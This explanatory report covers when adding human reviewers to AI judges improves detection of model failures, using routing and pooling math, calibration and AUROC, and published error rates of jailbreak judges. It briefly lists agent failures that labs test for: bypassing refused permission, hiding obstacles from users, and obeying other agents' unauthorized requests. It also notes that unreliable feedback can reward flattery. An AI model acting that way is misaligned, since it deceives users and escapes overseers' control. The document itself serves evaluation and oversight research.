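# Adding human reviewers to AI judges: when it improves the detection of model failures

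## AI judges, human reviewers and what counts as a vulnerability

In AI development, a judge is a person, an AI system or a combination of the two that decides whether a model's output or behaviour is acceptable. For a long time, judges were usually people, but developers now give much of the work to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An AI judge is a language model, or a simpler trained classifier, that makes the decision without human involvement. A hybrid judge combines an AI judge with human reviewers. Human review is expensive, so developers who already have an AI judge need to know whether adding people will catch more of a model's failures, and how many more.

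The first argument for AI judges is that they are faster and cheaper than human reviewers. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind recruited people online to check single sentences from the answers of Gemini, Google's model. Each reviewer checked about 25 sentences an hour. At that rate, 1,000 sentences take one person about 40 hours, and getting five opinions on each sentence takes about 200 person-hours. A developer can run an AI judge on the same batch much faster, and run it again the next day after changing the model. The AI judge in this experiment was also more accurate. It was right on 87.7% of sentences, while individual reviewers averaged 75.1%.

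Automatic scoring existed before language models, but it suited fewer tasks. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes older metrics that mostly counted the words an output shared with a reference text, which is little help when a question has many good answers. A language model can apply a written standard to new text. On many open-ended tasks its verdicts are nearly as good as a human's, though its error rate is well above zero.

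### How a language model becomes a judge

The simplest way to make an AI judge is to write a prompt. You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, put the operation in one line:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here J is the language model, and x is the answer, summary or record of an agent's actions that it judges (an agent is a model that acts, for instance by running code or using a browser). C is everything else the developer supplies, such as the user's request, the scoring instructions and perhaps a correct answer for comparison. The verdict, ŷ, can be a yes or no, a score, or a preference between two answers. Some judges also return an explanation and suggestions for improvement, which *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) treats as separate outputs. The yes-or-no verdict on a single output matters most for catching failures, because the better of two answers may still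 be harmful.

Much of the work goes into the scoring guide, or rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide the question. A holistic rubric yields one overall judgment. An analytic rubric yields separate scores for qualities such as accuracy and clarity. An atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no items, such as whether a medical answer recommends more than the maximum dose. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says in its guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* that vague rubrics produce inconsistent verdicts. It recommends using a separate AI judge for each dimension and allowing the judge to answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information to decide.

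A developer can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on example verdicts from people or another model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes an AI judge that combines such training with written instructions. A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of hand-labelled examples of safe and unsafe text and never receives the policy behind the labels. OpenAI's model receives the policy along with the content and outputs a verdict with its reasoning. A gaming forum could supply a rule about posts on cheating and revise it later without retraining the model. OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching the correct judgments of human experts. An "AI-only" judge can therefore reflect a good deal of human judgment before any reviewer joins it. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of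 good labels can still be more accurate than a judge that receives the policy.

Agents make this harder because the record of a task can look fine when the result is not. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the complete record of an attempt, from the outcome, the state of the world afterwards. An agent's transcript may end with a message that it has booked a flight while the airline's database holds no reservation. An AI judge that sees only the transcript can't detect this. A survey by You and colleagues covers a newer kind of AI judge that can gather its own evidence by opening files, running code or searching the web before giving a verdict. A human reviewer who sees only the transcript can't detect the failure either, so adding people helps here only if they also get access to the outcome.

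### Where developers use judges

During training, a judge's verdicts can serve as rewards, which make the model more likely to produce whatever the judge approves. Developers also use AI judges to filter the machine-generated text on which they train later models. Jain and colleagues warn that unreliable feedback can reward behaviour that only looks good, such as flattery or a misleading answer, and so teach the model to do more of it.

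Before releasing a new model, developers run it through fixed sets of tasks and have judges score the results against defined criteria. They repeat the tests on later models to see whether an old problem has come back.

After release, AI judges monitor live use. For OpenAI's image and video generators, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones during generation. In areas such as biology and self-harm, small, fast classifiers pick out relevant content for the slower reasoning model to review. In some launches, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power. To find failures nobody had thought to test for, researchers at OpenAI have also had models search real conversations for signs that a user was poorly served, including signs the user had not consciously noticed.

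### Vulnerabilities, and the difference between judging and searching

In computer security, a vulnerability is a hole in software that an attacker can use. In discussions of AI judges, the word often means any model failure that a judge ought to catch, such as a harmful answer, a false statement, a deception, an unsafe action or a bug in generated code. News coverage mixes the two senses. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models*, a syndicated report from August 2026, uses "vulnerabilities" both for flaws in models and for security holes that models might find in other people's systems. It also credits a 2024 paper by Jain and other DeepMind researchers with showing that human and AI oversight together identify vulnerabilities better. The failures in the fact-checking experiment were inaccurate sentences, though a reader of the news report could easily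 assume they were security holes.

The wide sense is useful because the same developer has to catch very different failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, lists failures that the company tests its GPT-6.2 models for, including agents bypassing an explicit refusal of permission, concealing from the user an obstacle that stopped the work, exposing sensitive data, or carrying out unauthorized requests from other agents. There is no reason to expect people to be equally good at spotting all of these, and a result about one kind of failure may not carry over to another.

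Judging also differs from searching for failures. A judge decides whether something went wrong in a given case, while a searcher invents prompts or situations to bring out bad behaviour. Anthropic separates the two tasks in Petri, its open-source set of alignment tests. One model, the auditor, plans a scenario and interacts with the model under test, often over many steps. A second model, the judge, then scores the transcript for traits such as deception. OpenAI also runs auditor agents that alter a task, observe the response and adapt their next attempt.

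A failure is detected only if a search brings it out and the judge then flags it. But the search and the judge need different measurements. Researchers can score a judge on a fixed set of cases whose correct verdicts they know, whereas nobody has a complete list of the failures that a search might have found. So an experiment in which people devise better attacks than a machine does is weak evidence that people would improve a judge.

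### Four ways to add people

Routing sends each case either to the AI judge or to human reviewers, usually according to the AI's confidence. For example, the AI judge might decide 850 of 1,000 cases by itself and leave the 150 it is least confident about to the reviewers.

With assistance, a human reviewer sees material from an AI and then makes the decision. The material can range from a few search results to a verdict with reasons.

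In pooling, the AI judge and one or more humans give separate verdicts on the same case. These are then combined by a vote, an average or a fixed rule, such as flagging every output that either side flags.

An audit sample is a subset of cases that humans label to measure or correct an AI judge. For example, a developer might have experts label 200 of 10,000 cases and use those labels to estimate how many vulnerabilities the AI judge misses.

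Papers use different names for these arrangements. Jain and colleagues use "hybridization" both for routing and for averaging human and AI ratings, and Anthropic's guide lists "spot-check sampling" among the methods of human grading. Developers can also combine arrangements, for instance by routing uncertain cases to people and giving those people AI assistance. Audit samples differ from the other arrangements because most of the AI judge's verdicts go through unchanged. The developer learns the error rate and may improve the prompt or rubric as a result, but the reviewers catch only the failures in the sample.

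### Scoring a judge

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are vulnerable. An AI judge catches 80 of them and raises 45 false alarms.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Sound | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of real vulnerabilities that the judge flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that are real vulnerabilities, here 80 of 125, or 64%. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here 935 of 1,000 (80 vulnerable outputs and 855 sound ones), or 93.5%.

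Accuracy is high even though the judge missed one vulnerability in five, because most outputs are sound and most of the correct verdicts are easy passes. A judge that never flagged anything would have a recall of zero but an accuracy of 90% here, or 99% if only 10 outputs in 1,000 were vulnerable. Accuracy can even rise while detection gets worse. A judge that flagged fewer outputs, catching 55 vulnerabilities and raising 5 false alarms, would have an accuracy of 95%, higher than the first judge's, but it would miss 45 vulnerabilities instead of 20. Recall alone is no safer a guide, because a judge can reach 100% by flagging everything. Its precision would then be 10%, and someone would have to sort through 900 false alarms.

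All these figures depend on knowing which 100 outputs are vulnerable. Researchers score a judge against reference labels, the verdicts they treat as correct, which are also called golden labels or ground truth. These labels usually come from people. Jain and colleagues took theirs from high-quality human raters and counted a verdict as right when it matched the label. Studies of human reviewers therefore often score people against other people, who presumably had more skill or more time.

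Reference answers can be wrong too, or a scoring rule can apply them badly. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test for AI agents. One fault was a rule that rejected 96.12 because the expected answer was 96.124991… After researchers fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, it scored 95%. Errors in human labels can likewise make a judge's score too low. If 10 of the 45 false alarms in the example were real vulnerabilities that the human labellers had missed, the judge's true precision would be 72% instead of 64%, and its recall nearly 82%.

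Majority voting, a common way to improve human verdicts, takes the most common verdict of several reviewers on the same case. It works to the extent that reviewers make different mistakes. If one reviewer misreads a source, the others outvote that person, but if most of them believe a misleading web page, the vote is wrong too. In the DeepMind experiment, each sentence had between five and six human ratings on average. Majority voting raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6%, still below the AI judge's 87.7%. A comparison between "humans" and an AI judge therefore depends on whether the human figure is for one reviewer or a panel.

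The rise from 75.1% to 80.6% is 5.5 percentage points. It is also a 7% relative increase and removes about 22% of the errors, so a writer can make it sound small or large without misstating anything. Percentage points are easier to convert into cases. In the example, one more percentage point of recall means one more vulnerability caught, while one more percentage point of accuracy means ten more correct verdicts. All ten could come from the judge raising fewer false alarms, in which case it would still miss the same 20 vulnerabilities.

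## When a second judge can help: the theory

Whether a human reviewer improves on an AI judge depends on how often the two make mistakes on the same outputs. Suppose both of them check 1,000 outputs. The AI judge is right on 880 and the human on 800, and their verdicts line up like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 730 | 150 | 880 |
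| AI wrong | 70 | 50 | 120 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) name the two outcomes in which only one judge is right. Opportunity, P(human right, AI wrong), is the share of cases where taking the human's verdict would correct an AI error, here 7%. Risk, P(human wrong, AI right), is the share where taking the human's verdict would replace a correct AI verdict with a wrong one, here 15%.

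An oracle router is an imaginary router that picks the right verdict whenever either judge has it. It fails only on the 50 outputs that both judges get wrong, so its accuracy is

P(AI right) + opportunity = 88% + 7% = 95%

Starting from the human's accuracy gives the same total, P(human right) + risk, or 80% + 15%. The oracle router's accuracy therefore exceeds the AI's by the opportunity and the human's by the risk. Its gain over the better single judge is the smaller of the two, here 7 percentage points. No method of choosing between these two judges' verdicts can gain more.

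Requiring a human and an AI together to beat the better of the two alone is a stricter test than many studies of AI assistance have used. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people with AI advice often beat people without it because the AI is more accurate and they can copy it, which doesn't show that the person adds anything. A developer who already has an AI judge needs the human and AI together to beat the AI alone.

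The two accuracies don't settle how large the opportunity is. If the human were wrong on all 120 of the AI's errors, the opportunity would be zero, even though the human would still be right on 800 outputs. If the human were right on all 120, it would be 12% and the oracle router would never fail. Shi and colleagues write the relationship as

opportunity = P(human right) × P(AI wrong) − C

where C is the covariance of the errors, meaning the share of cases both judges get wrong minus the share one would expect if their errors were independent. In the example, independence would predict that both fail on 0.20 × 0.12 = 2.4% of cases. They actually fail together on 5%, so C is 2.6% and the opportunity is 9.6% − 2.6% = 7%. Outputs that are hard for everyone push C up.

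### The gain from routing

A real router doesn't know who is right. It sends some cases to humans and accepts whatever they decide. Where both judges are right or both are wrong, this changes nothing. The gain over the AI alone is therefore the number of routed cases where only the human is right, minus the number where only the AI is right. Dividing by all cases gives a formula that is easier to use:

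gain = share of cases sent to humans × (human accuracy − AI accuracy, both on those cases)

Suppose the developer sorts the same 1,000 outputs by the AI judge's confidence.

| Outputs, by AI confidence | AI right | Human right | Change if humans decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 150 | 90 | 105 | +15 |
| Next 150 | 130 | 110 | −20 |
| Remaining 700 | 660 | 585 | −75 |

Sending the lowest 150 to humans gains 0.15 × (70% − 60%) = 1.5 points. This is well short of the oracle router's 7 points, but it comes from a reviewer who is 8 points less accurate than the AI overall. If the developer sends 300 outputs to humans instead, the hybrid judge is half a point worse than the AI alone, because the AI is right on 220 of those outputs and the human on 215. The routing result from Jain and colleagues fits the formula. Humans took 14.6% of the cases and were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI on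 them, for a gain of about 1.6 points.

The formula also shows that human review of a small share of cases can help only slightly. If humans see 5% of cases, even a 20-point advantage on those cases adds only one point overall.

A developer who wants to catch vulnerabilities should apply the same formula to the vulnerable outputs alone. The gain in recall is the share of vulnerable outputs that reach humans, multiplied by how much higher the humans' recall is than the AI judge's on those outputs. Even good reviewers can't catch a harmful answer that the AI judge passes with high confidence, because they never see it.

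Routing needs judges whose errors differ and a signal that identifies the cases where they differ. *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams* (Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues, 2023) also separates identifying such cases from exploiting them. Judges can make different errors even when no signal identifies those cases. For example, Shi and colleagues measured an opportunity of 12.7% on safety-related tasks, but their routers on average did not outperform the better single judge.

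### Why a calibrated score can be useless for routing

The usual signal for routing is the AI judge's own confidence, which is usually tested for calibration. A judge is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that verdicts at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. A router needs more than calibration, as a counterexample in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) shows. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

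The AI judge in the example could do the same by assigning 88% confidence to all 1,000 verdicts. A developer who then sent 150 cases to humans would be choosing them at random. The AI would be right on about 132 of them and the human on about 120, so routing would lose about 12 correct verdicts.

This score lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) describes it as the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The three scores below are all calibrated and belong to a judge with 120 errors in 1,000 verdicts.

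| Stated confidence | AUROC | Errors among 150 least confident verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| 88% on every verdict | 0.50 | about 18 |
| 90% on 500, 86% on 500 | 0.55 | about 21 |
| 93% on 850, 60% on 150 | 0.70 | 60 |

The bottom row is the judge from the routing example. Routing worked there because half of the judge's errors are in the low-confidence group. The other half are among the 850 verdicts that no human would see. With the score in the middle row, humans would have to be right on more than 86% of the cases they received for routing to gain anything. A perfect score would place all 120 errors below every correct verdict. Sending only those 120 to humans would then yield the full 7 points, because humans would have no correct verdicts to overturn.

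Real confidence scores are far from perfect. Yona and colleagues reviewed published AUROC values for language models answering factual questions and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its correct answers along with the wrong ones. At an AUROC of 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28% of its correct answers, and that share fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. A routing system would send the withheld answers to reviewers. These figures come from question answering, but the same arithmetic applies to judging outputs. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROC values near 0.50 on tasks that involve detecting deception, so confidence there was no better than chance at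 separating right answers from wrong ones.

Improving calibration does little about this. A common fix is to rescale the scores, for instance by turning every 95% into 85%, but if the cases stay in the same order, the same 150 still go to the humans. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that calibration error and AUROC were only weakly correlated across models, in some cases hardly at all. A developer who wants to route cases should therefore ask for the AUROC rather than rely on a calibration chart.

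### Selective prediction and learning to defer

For decades before language models, researchers studied when a machine should decline to decide. In selective prediction, a classifier answers when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise returns "don't know". Its coverage is the share of cases it answers. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the classifier's confidence tracks its accuracy, also lowers the error rate on the cases it still answers.

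Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how to choose the threshold with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. The developer sets a target error rate and a small tolerated chance of missing it, and supplies a sample of correctly labeled cases. The algorithm sorts the sample by confidence and tries a threshold in the middle. It counts the errors among the cases above that threshold and calculates the highest true error rate that is still plausible given the count. If this bound is under the target, the algorithm lowers the threshold to keep more cases. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. It repeats these steps a few times, halving the search range each time, until it settles on a threshold. The method needs only a score that ranks cases well, so the confidence values don't have to be true probabilities.

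They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with a network that was right on 93.5% of images. For a target error rate of 1%, the network kept about 79% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of them. By subtraction, it was right on only about 73% of the images it set aside. To improve the system, a human who took over those images would have to beat only 73%, not 93.5%. The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled sample. That assumption may not hold when an AI judge evaluates a new model or faces a new kind of attack.

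Selective prediction ignores what happens to the cases the machine declines. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, brought the human into the calculation and called the result learning to defer. The AI trains to minimize the loss (the penalty for errors) of the whole system:

total loss = sum over cases of [(1 − s) × AI's loss + s × human's loss]

Here s is 1 if the AI passes the case to the human and 0 if it decides by itself. The older approach replaces the human's loss with a fixed penalty for every case passed on. Madras and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent when the human's loss is the same on every case, but real people's losses vary from case to case. They give the example of a model that is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment. If it passes every such case to a doctor who is even worse at them, the system performs worse. The model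 should decide those cases itself, even when its confidence is low.

They tested this on COMPAS, a dataset on whether criminal defendants reoffended. A second network simulated the human. It had a piece of information that the model lacked, but the researchers flipped its decisions 30% of the time for defendants below the average age, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The best systems that learned to defer were still more accurate than either the model or the simulated human alone, because they deferred mostly on older defendants, where the simulated human was reliable. The result supports the idea that a weaker judge can help a stronger one. But the simulated human's weakness depended on a single variable that the model could see, and human reviewers' weaknesses are unlikely to follow such a simple pattern.

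Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when all errors cost the same. The system should defer a case when

P(AI's best verdict is right, given the case) ≤ P(human is right, given the case)

The AI's and the reviewers' chances of being right both vary from case to case, so a single confidence threshold is generally not optimal. Suppose an AI judge is 60% confident in its verdicts on a possible misquotation and a possible subtle bug in some code. If reviewers are right on 75% of such quotations and 45% of such bugs, only the quotation should go to them. The rule also covers reviewers with information that the AI lacks, such as access to the database where an agent's booking should appear, because it depends only on how often they are right.

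Mozannar and Sontag show that a natural way to apply the rule can fail: training the AI judge by itself, estimating the human's accuracy separately, and comparing the two for each case. In their toy example, the expert perfectly handles the larger of two groups of cases. A simple classifier trained on both groups fits neither. Training it only on the smaller group would work better, because the expert can handle the rest. The researchers expect this specialization to help most when the model or its training data is limited, so it probably matters more for a small safety classifier than for a large language model that a developer only prompts.

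Their framework also allows unequal costs. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) gives the cost of deferring as α × (1 if the expert is wrong, 0 if right) + β, where β is a fixed penalty for consulting the expert. When β is above zero, a slight human advantage is no longer enough to justify sending the case to the human. Any version of the method needs records of human verdicts alongside correct labels. If the developer collects these only on cases where the AI was unsure, the developer will have no data on whether humans would have caught the AI's confident mistakes.

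### Pooling and correlated errors

Routing takes one judge's verdict on each case. A pooled system can use both, and give more weight to whichever judge is more confident. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out when this pays in a statistical model where each judge gives every possible label a noisy score. A judge's strength, a, measures how far the correct label's score tends to stand out from the noise, and ρ is the correlation between two judges' scores. With the noise level set to 1, the accuracy of an ideally combined pair rises with a quantity r:

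two AI judges of equal strength: r² = 2a² / (1 + ρ)

a human and an AI: r² = (a_H² + a_AI² − 2ρ·a_H·a_AI) / (1 − ρ²)

Steyvers and colleagues call a human-AI pair complementary when it beats both a pair of humans and a pair of AIs. This is a useful alternative to comparing the pair with a single AI, because a developer who can afford a second judge could also buy another AI. They estimated correlations of roughly 0.33 between human and machine and 0.71 between two machines. With those values, the formulas imply that a human needs about 72% of the AI's strength to be a better partner for it than a second AI. If human and machine errors were uncorrelated, about 41% would be enough.

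The same formulas can answer the question about the AI alone, for which r² is simply a_AI². Adding a human raises it by

(a_H − ρ·a_AI)² / (1 − ρ²)

For a human with 70% of the AI's strength, the increase in r² is about 18% when the correlation is 0.3 and under 2% when it is 0.6. The increase is zero when the human's relative strength equals the correlation. It is never negative, but only because an ideal combination gives each judge exactly the right weight. A plain average or a vote doesn't adjust the weights this way, and can easily do worse than the AI alone.

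The correlations came from an experiment in which 145 people and five image-recognition networks sorted 4,800 distorted photographs into 16 classes. Human-machine pairs beat pairs of the same kind only within a fairly narrow range where humans and machines were about equally accurate. Asking people whether their confidence was low, medium or high also helped, raising the pair's accuracy on the most distorted images from 73.8% to 74.8%. Language models may differ less from people than those networks did, since they learn from human writing.

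### Flagging whatever either judge flags

If missing a vulnerability is the main worry, the simplest way to pool verdicts is to flag an output when either judge flags it. In the previous section's example, 100 of 1,000 outputs are vulnerable, and the AI judge catches 80 of them while raising 45 false alarms among the 900 sound outputs (5%). Suppose a human joins as the second judge, catching 60% of vulnerabilities and raising false alarms on 10% of sound outputs.

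If their errors are independent, a vulnerability is missed only when both miss it, which happens 0.20 × 0.40 = 8% of the time, so recall rises from 80% to 92%. A sound output is accepted only when both accept it, which happens 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% of the time, so false alarms rise from 45 to about 130. The hybrid judge catches 12 more vulnerabilities but wrongly flags about 85 more sound outputs, so its accuracy falls from 93.5% to about 86%.

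The result changes considerably when the human and the AI make the same errors. In the "partial overlap" row below, the human catches only 5 of the AI's 20 misses, and 25 of the human's false alarms are on outputs that the AI also flagged by mistake. With full overlap, the human catches none of the AI's misses.

| | Vulnerabilities caught | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
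| AI alone | 80 | 45 | 64% | 93.5% |
| Either flags, independent errors | 92 | about 130 | 41% | 86% |
| Either flags, partial overlap | 85 | 110 | 44% | 87.5% |
| Either flags, full overlap | 80 | 90 | 47% | 89% |

Accuracy improves down the last three rows, but the benefit of adding the human disappears. A developer who compared these arrangements by accuracy would pick the one in which the human adds nothing.

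Whether the rule is worth using depends on k, the harm of a miss divided by the harm of a false alarm. With independent errors, the human prevents 12 misses but adds about 85 false alarms, so the rule is worth using if k is above roughly 7. With partial overlap, the human prevents 5 misses and adds 65 false alarms, so k has to exceed 13. With full overlap, no value of k is high enough. For a typo in a summary, k may well be below 7. For instructions that help someone build a weapon, k could be in the thousands, which would justify a great many false alarms even if the reviewer catches only a few extra cases.

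Adding a second judge is harder to justify when vulnerabilities are rare. If only 10 outputs in 1,000 were vulnerable, the same independent human would catch 1.2 more of them on average and add about 94 false alarms, so k would have to be nearly 80 to justify adding the human.

Human review also takes time. The human can skip the 125 outputs that the AI has already flagged but has to read the other 875. At the 25 items an hour that Jain and colleagues measured for checking single sentences, this takes 35 hours, or about three hours for each extra vulnerability. The developer should also check whether the AI judge alone could reach 92% recall with fewer than 130 false alarms if its threshold for flagging were lower. If it could, adding the human would have no advantage over lowering the threshold.

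Many developers would find it more natural to have people review only what the AI flags, which is far less work. An output is then flagged only if both judges flag it. If their errors are independent, false alarms drop from 45 to about 5 and accuracy rises to 94%, but recall falls from 80% to 48% because the human wrongly clears 32 of the 80 vulnerabilities the AI caught. These reviewers can raise precision, but they can't catch anything the AI judge missed.

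## How often AI judges are wrong when checked against human labels

Much of the evidence on AI judges' errors comes from testing jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model fulfil harmful requests it would normally refuse. Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that got a harmful answer. An AI judge typically decides which answers count as harmful, so the published rate includes its errors.

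### Four judges on the same 596 responses

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, checked four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests for testing models. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao used their majority verdict as the reference label. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier, a language model fine-tuned to judge such responses. The other three were small general-purpose models, given a short prompt to decide whether the response complied with the harmful request.

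| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 90.1% | about 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 77.2% | about 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 62.1% | about 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 57.1% | about 3% |

About 270 of the responses (45%) were harmful according to the human labels. The last column, calculated from precision and recall, shows the success rate a researcher would have published after relying on that judge alone. The classifier caught about 263 of the harmful responses and wrongly flagged about 52 harmless ones. Qwen2.5-3B caught 16 of the harmful responses, and its accuracy of 57% was only slightly above the 55% that a judge would have scored by flagging nothing.

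Human reviewers would need to help these judges in very different ways. The classifier missed about seven harmful responses, so reviewers could improve recall only slightly, but they could correct false alarms by reading the responses it flagged. Nearly all of the Qwen models' errors are among the responses they passed, so reviewers would have to read those.

Gao didn't tune the prompts, so better wording might have raised the three models' recall. The classifier also had an advantage, because HarmBench's developers built this set to validate it. But three newer small models had similar trouble in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026), which asked them for a plain yes or no. On HarmBench responses, their F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.03 to 0.65. A rule that counts every response as harmful unless it opens with a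 stock refusal phrase scored 0.74. On a separate set of labelled responses, two of the models missed 74% and 82% of the substantive harmful answers. The third missed only 30%, but flagged 38% of generic refusals.

A more careful setup makes fewer errors, though it can still miss many failures. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, tested jailbreaks on flagship models for the research organisation FAR.AI, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. It scored each response for compliance, relevance and harmful content, and a jailbreak counted as successful only if all three scores passed a threshold. Team members labelled 600 attempts by hand, and the judge's verdicts matched theirs on 89.0%. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successful, but it missed 23.6% of the successful ones. The miss rate was 11.4% for cyberattacks and 33% for biology. These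 figures imply that about 58 of the 66 disagreements were misses. Requiring all three scores to pass probably caused some of the misses, just as requiring two judges to agree lowers recall.

An AI judge's overall agreement with human labels is a poor guide to which kinds of errors it makes. In two unrelated validations, the judges each matched the human labels on 86.7% of responses. For *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 responses. The judge missed 26 harmful responses, about 13% of all the harmful ones (calculated from the published precision), and raised 10 false alarms. For *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a human annotator checked 855 responses from agents that store information from earlier tasks. The judge missed 2 unsafe responses and raised 112 false alarms. A reviewer could fix nearly all of this second judge's errors by reading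 the 287 responses it flagged, but most of the first judge's errors were in responses it had passed as safe.

### New attacks and new models

Researchers usually validate a judge once, on a fixed set of responses. Other researchers then use it on models and attacks that weren't in that set. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests how this affects the judge's accuracy.

The researchers ran five attack methods, including simply asking, on four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 HarmBench requests. An AI judge called StrongREJECT screened all the outputs, and people labelled only outputs that it had flagged. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs, and hired labellers who had passed a ten-example quiz labelled another 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with them on 95%. The scale ran from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance),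 and a score of 3 (partial compliance) or higher counted as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked.

1,437 of the 6,642 labelled outputs (22%) were harmful by this standard, so nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags in the sample were false alarms.

The researchers then ran four other judges, including the HarmBench classifier, on 2,746 of the outputs. Half of these were harmful, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and on average the judges did only slightly better. When the attacker had asked directly for harmful content, the HarmBench classifier was right on 45% of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of outputs from the larger Gemma model.

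The paper attributes the drop to three kinds of change:

- Some attacks produce garbled text unlike the examples a judge learned from.
- Models differ in how they write, and the smaller ones' outputs were slightly harder to judge.
- Topics differ too, since subtle propaganda may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

The effects also interact. Llama's answers to simple requests were among the hardest outputs to judge, but Gemma's were much easier. A judge's accuracy on one combination of request type and model is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on another.

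Changing the threshold for flagging doesn't solve this. One judge, JailJudge, was poor at separating harmful from harmless outputs from Llama. Its AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, and random guessing would score 0.5.

False alarms also add up when an attack makes many attempts. One of the methods, Best-of-N, can make up to 10,000 attempts per request, and a standard test counts the attack as successful if the judge flags any of them. Even at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless answers would produce about ten flags. In one of the paper's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of any attack, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision.

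### Changing the judge changes the result

*When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) compared different judges on the same responses. The researchers used Garak, an open-source program that runs many kinds of attack on a model and reports how often each succeeds. Most of Garak's built-in judges are simple rules, such as a search for certain phrases. The researchers collected about 23,000 responses from three models in 25 attack categories, and had both Garak's judges and the language model Grok-4.1 judge them.

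The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half of responses in six of those. In one category they differed on 97% of responses, so the reported success rate there depended almost entirely on which judge was used.

Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a referee in the 22 categories to estimate which verdicts were better. The built-in judges agreed with GPT-5.2 on 72% of responses and Grok agreed with it on 89%, although the built-in judges did better in four categories. These percentages measure agreement with GPT-5.2, not with human labels. One of the researchers checked 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. If Grok and GPT-5.2 tend to make the same mistakes, the 89% overstates Grok's accuracy.

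Other researchers have found gaps of similar size. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of jailbreaks spread over several messages, the success rates given by two recent safety judges, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, differed by about 30% for two of the models. Davis and colleagues got success rates from 6% to 88% for the same attack method by changing only the judging model. That range overstates the effect on scoring, because the judge also guided the attack, so each judge scored a different run.

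Even the ranking of judges can reverse from one dataset to another. Lin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate*, built HAJailBench, a set of 11,100 human-labelled responses from 11 models under 12 attack methods. They report Cohen's kappa, which adjusts agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

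A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge on HAJailBench | Kappa with human labels |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a prompt | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-14B, three rounds of debate | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-14B, no debate | 0.57 |
| ShieldGemma-9B, a safety classifier | 0.35 |
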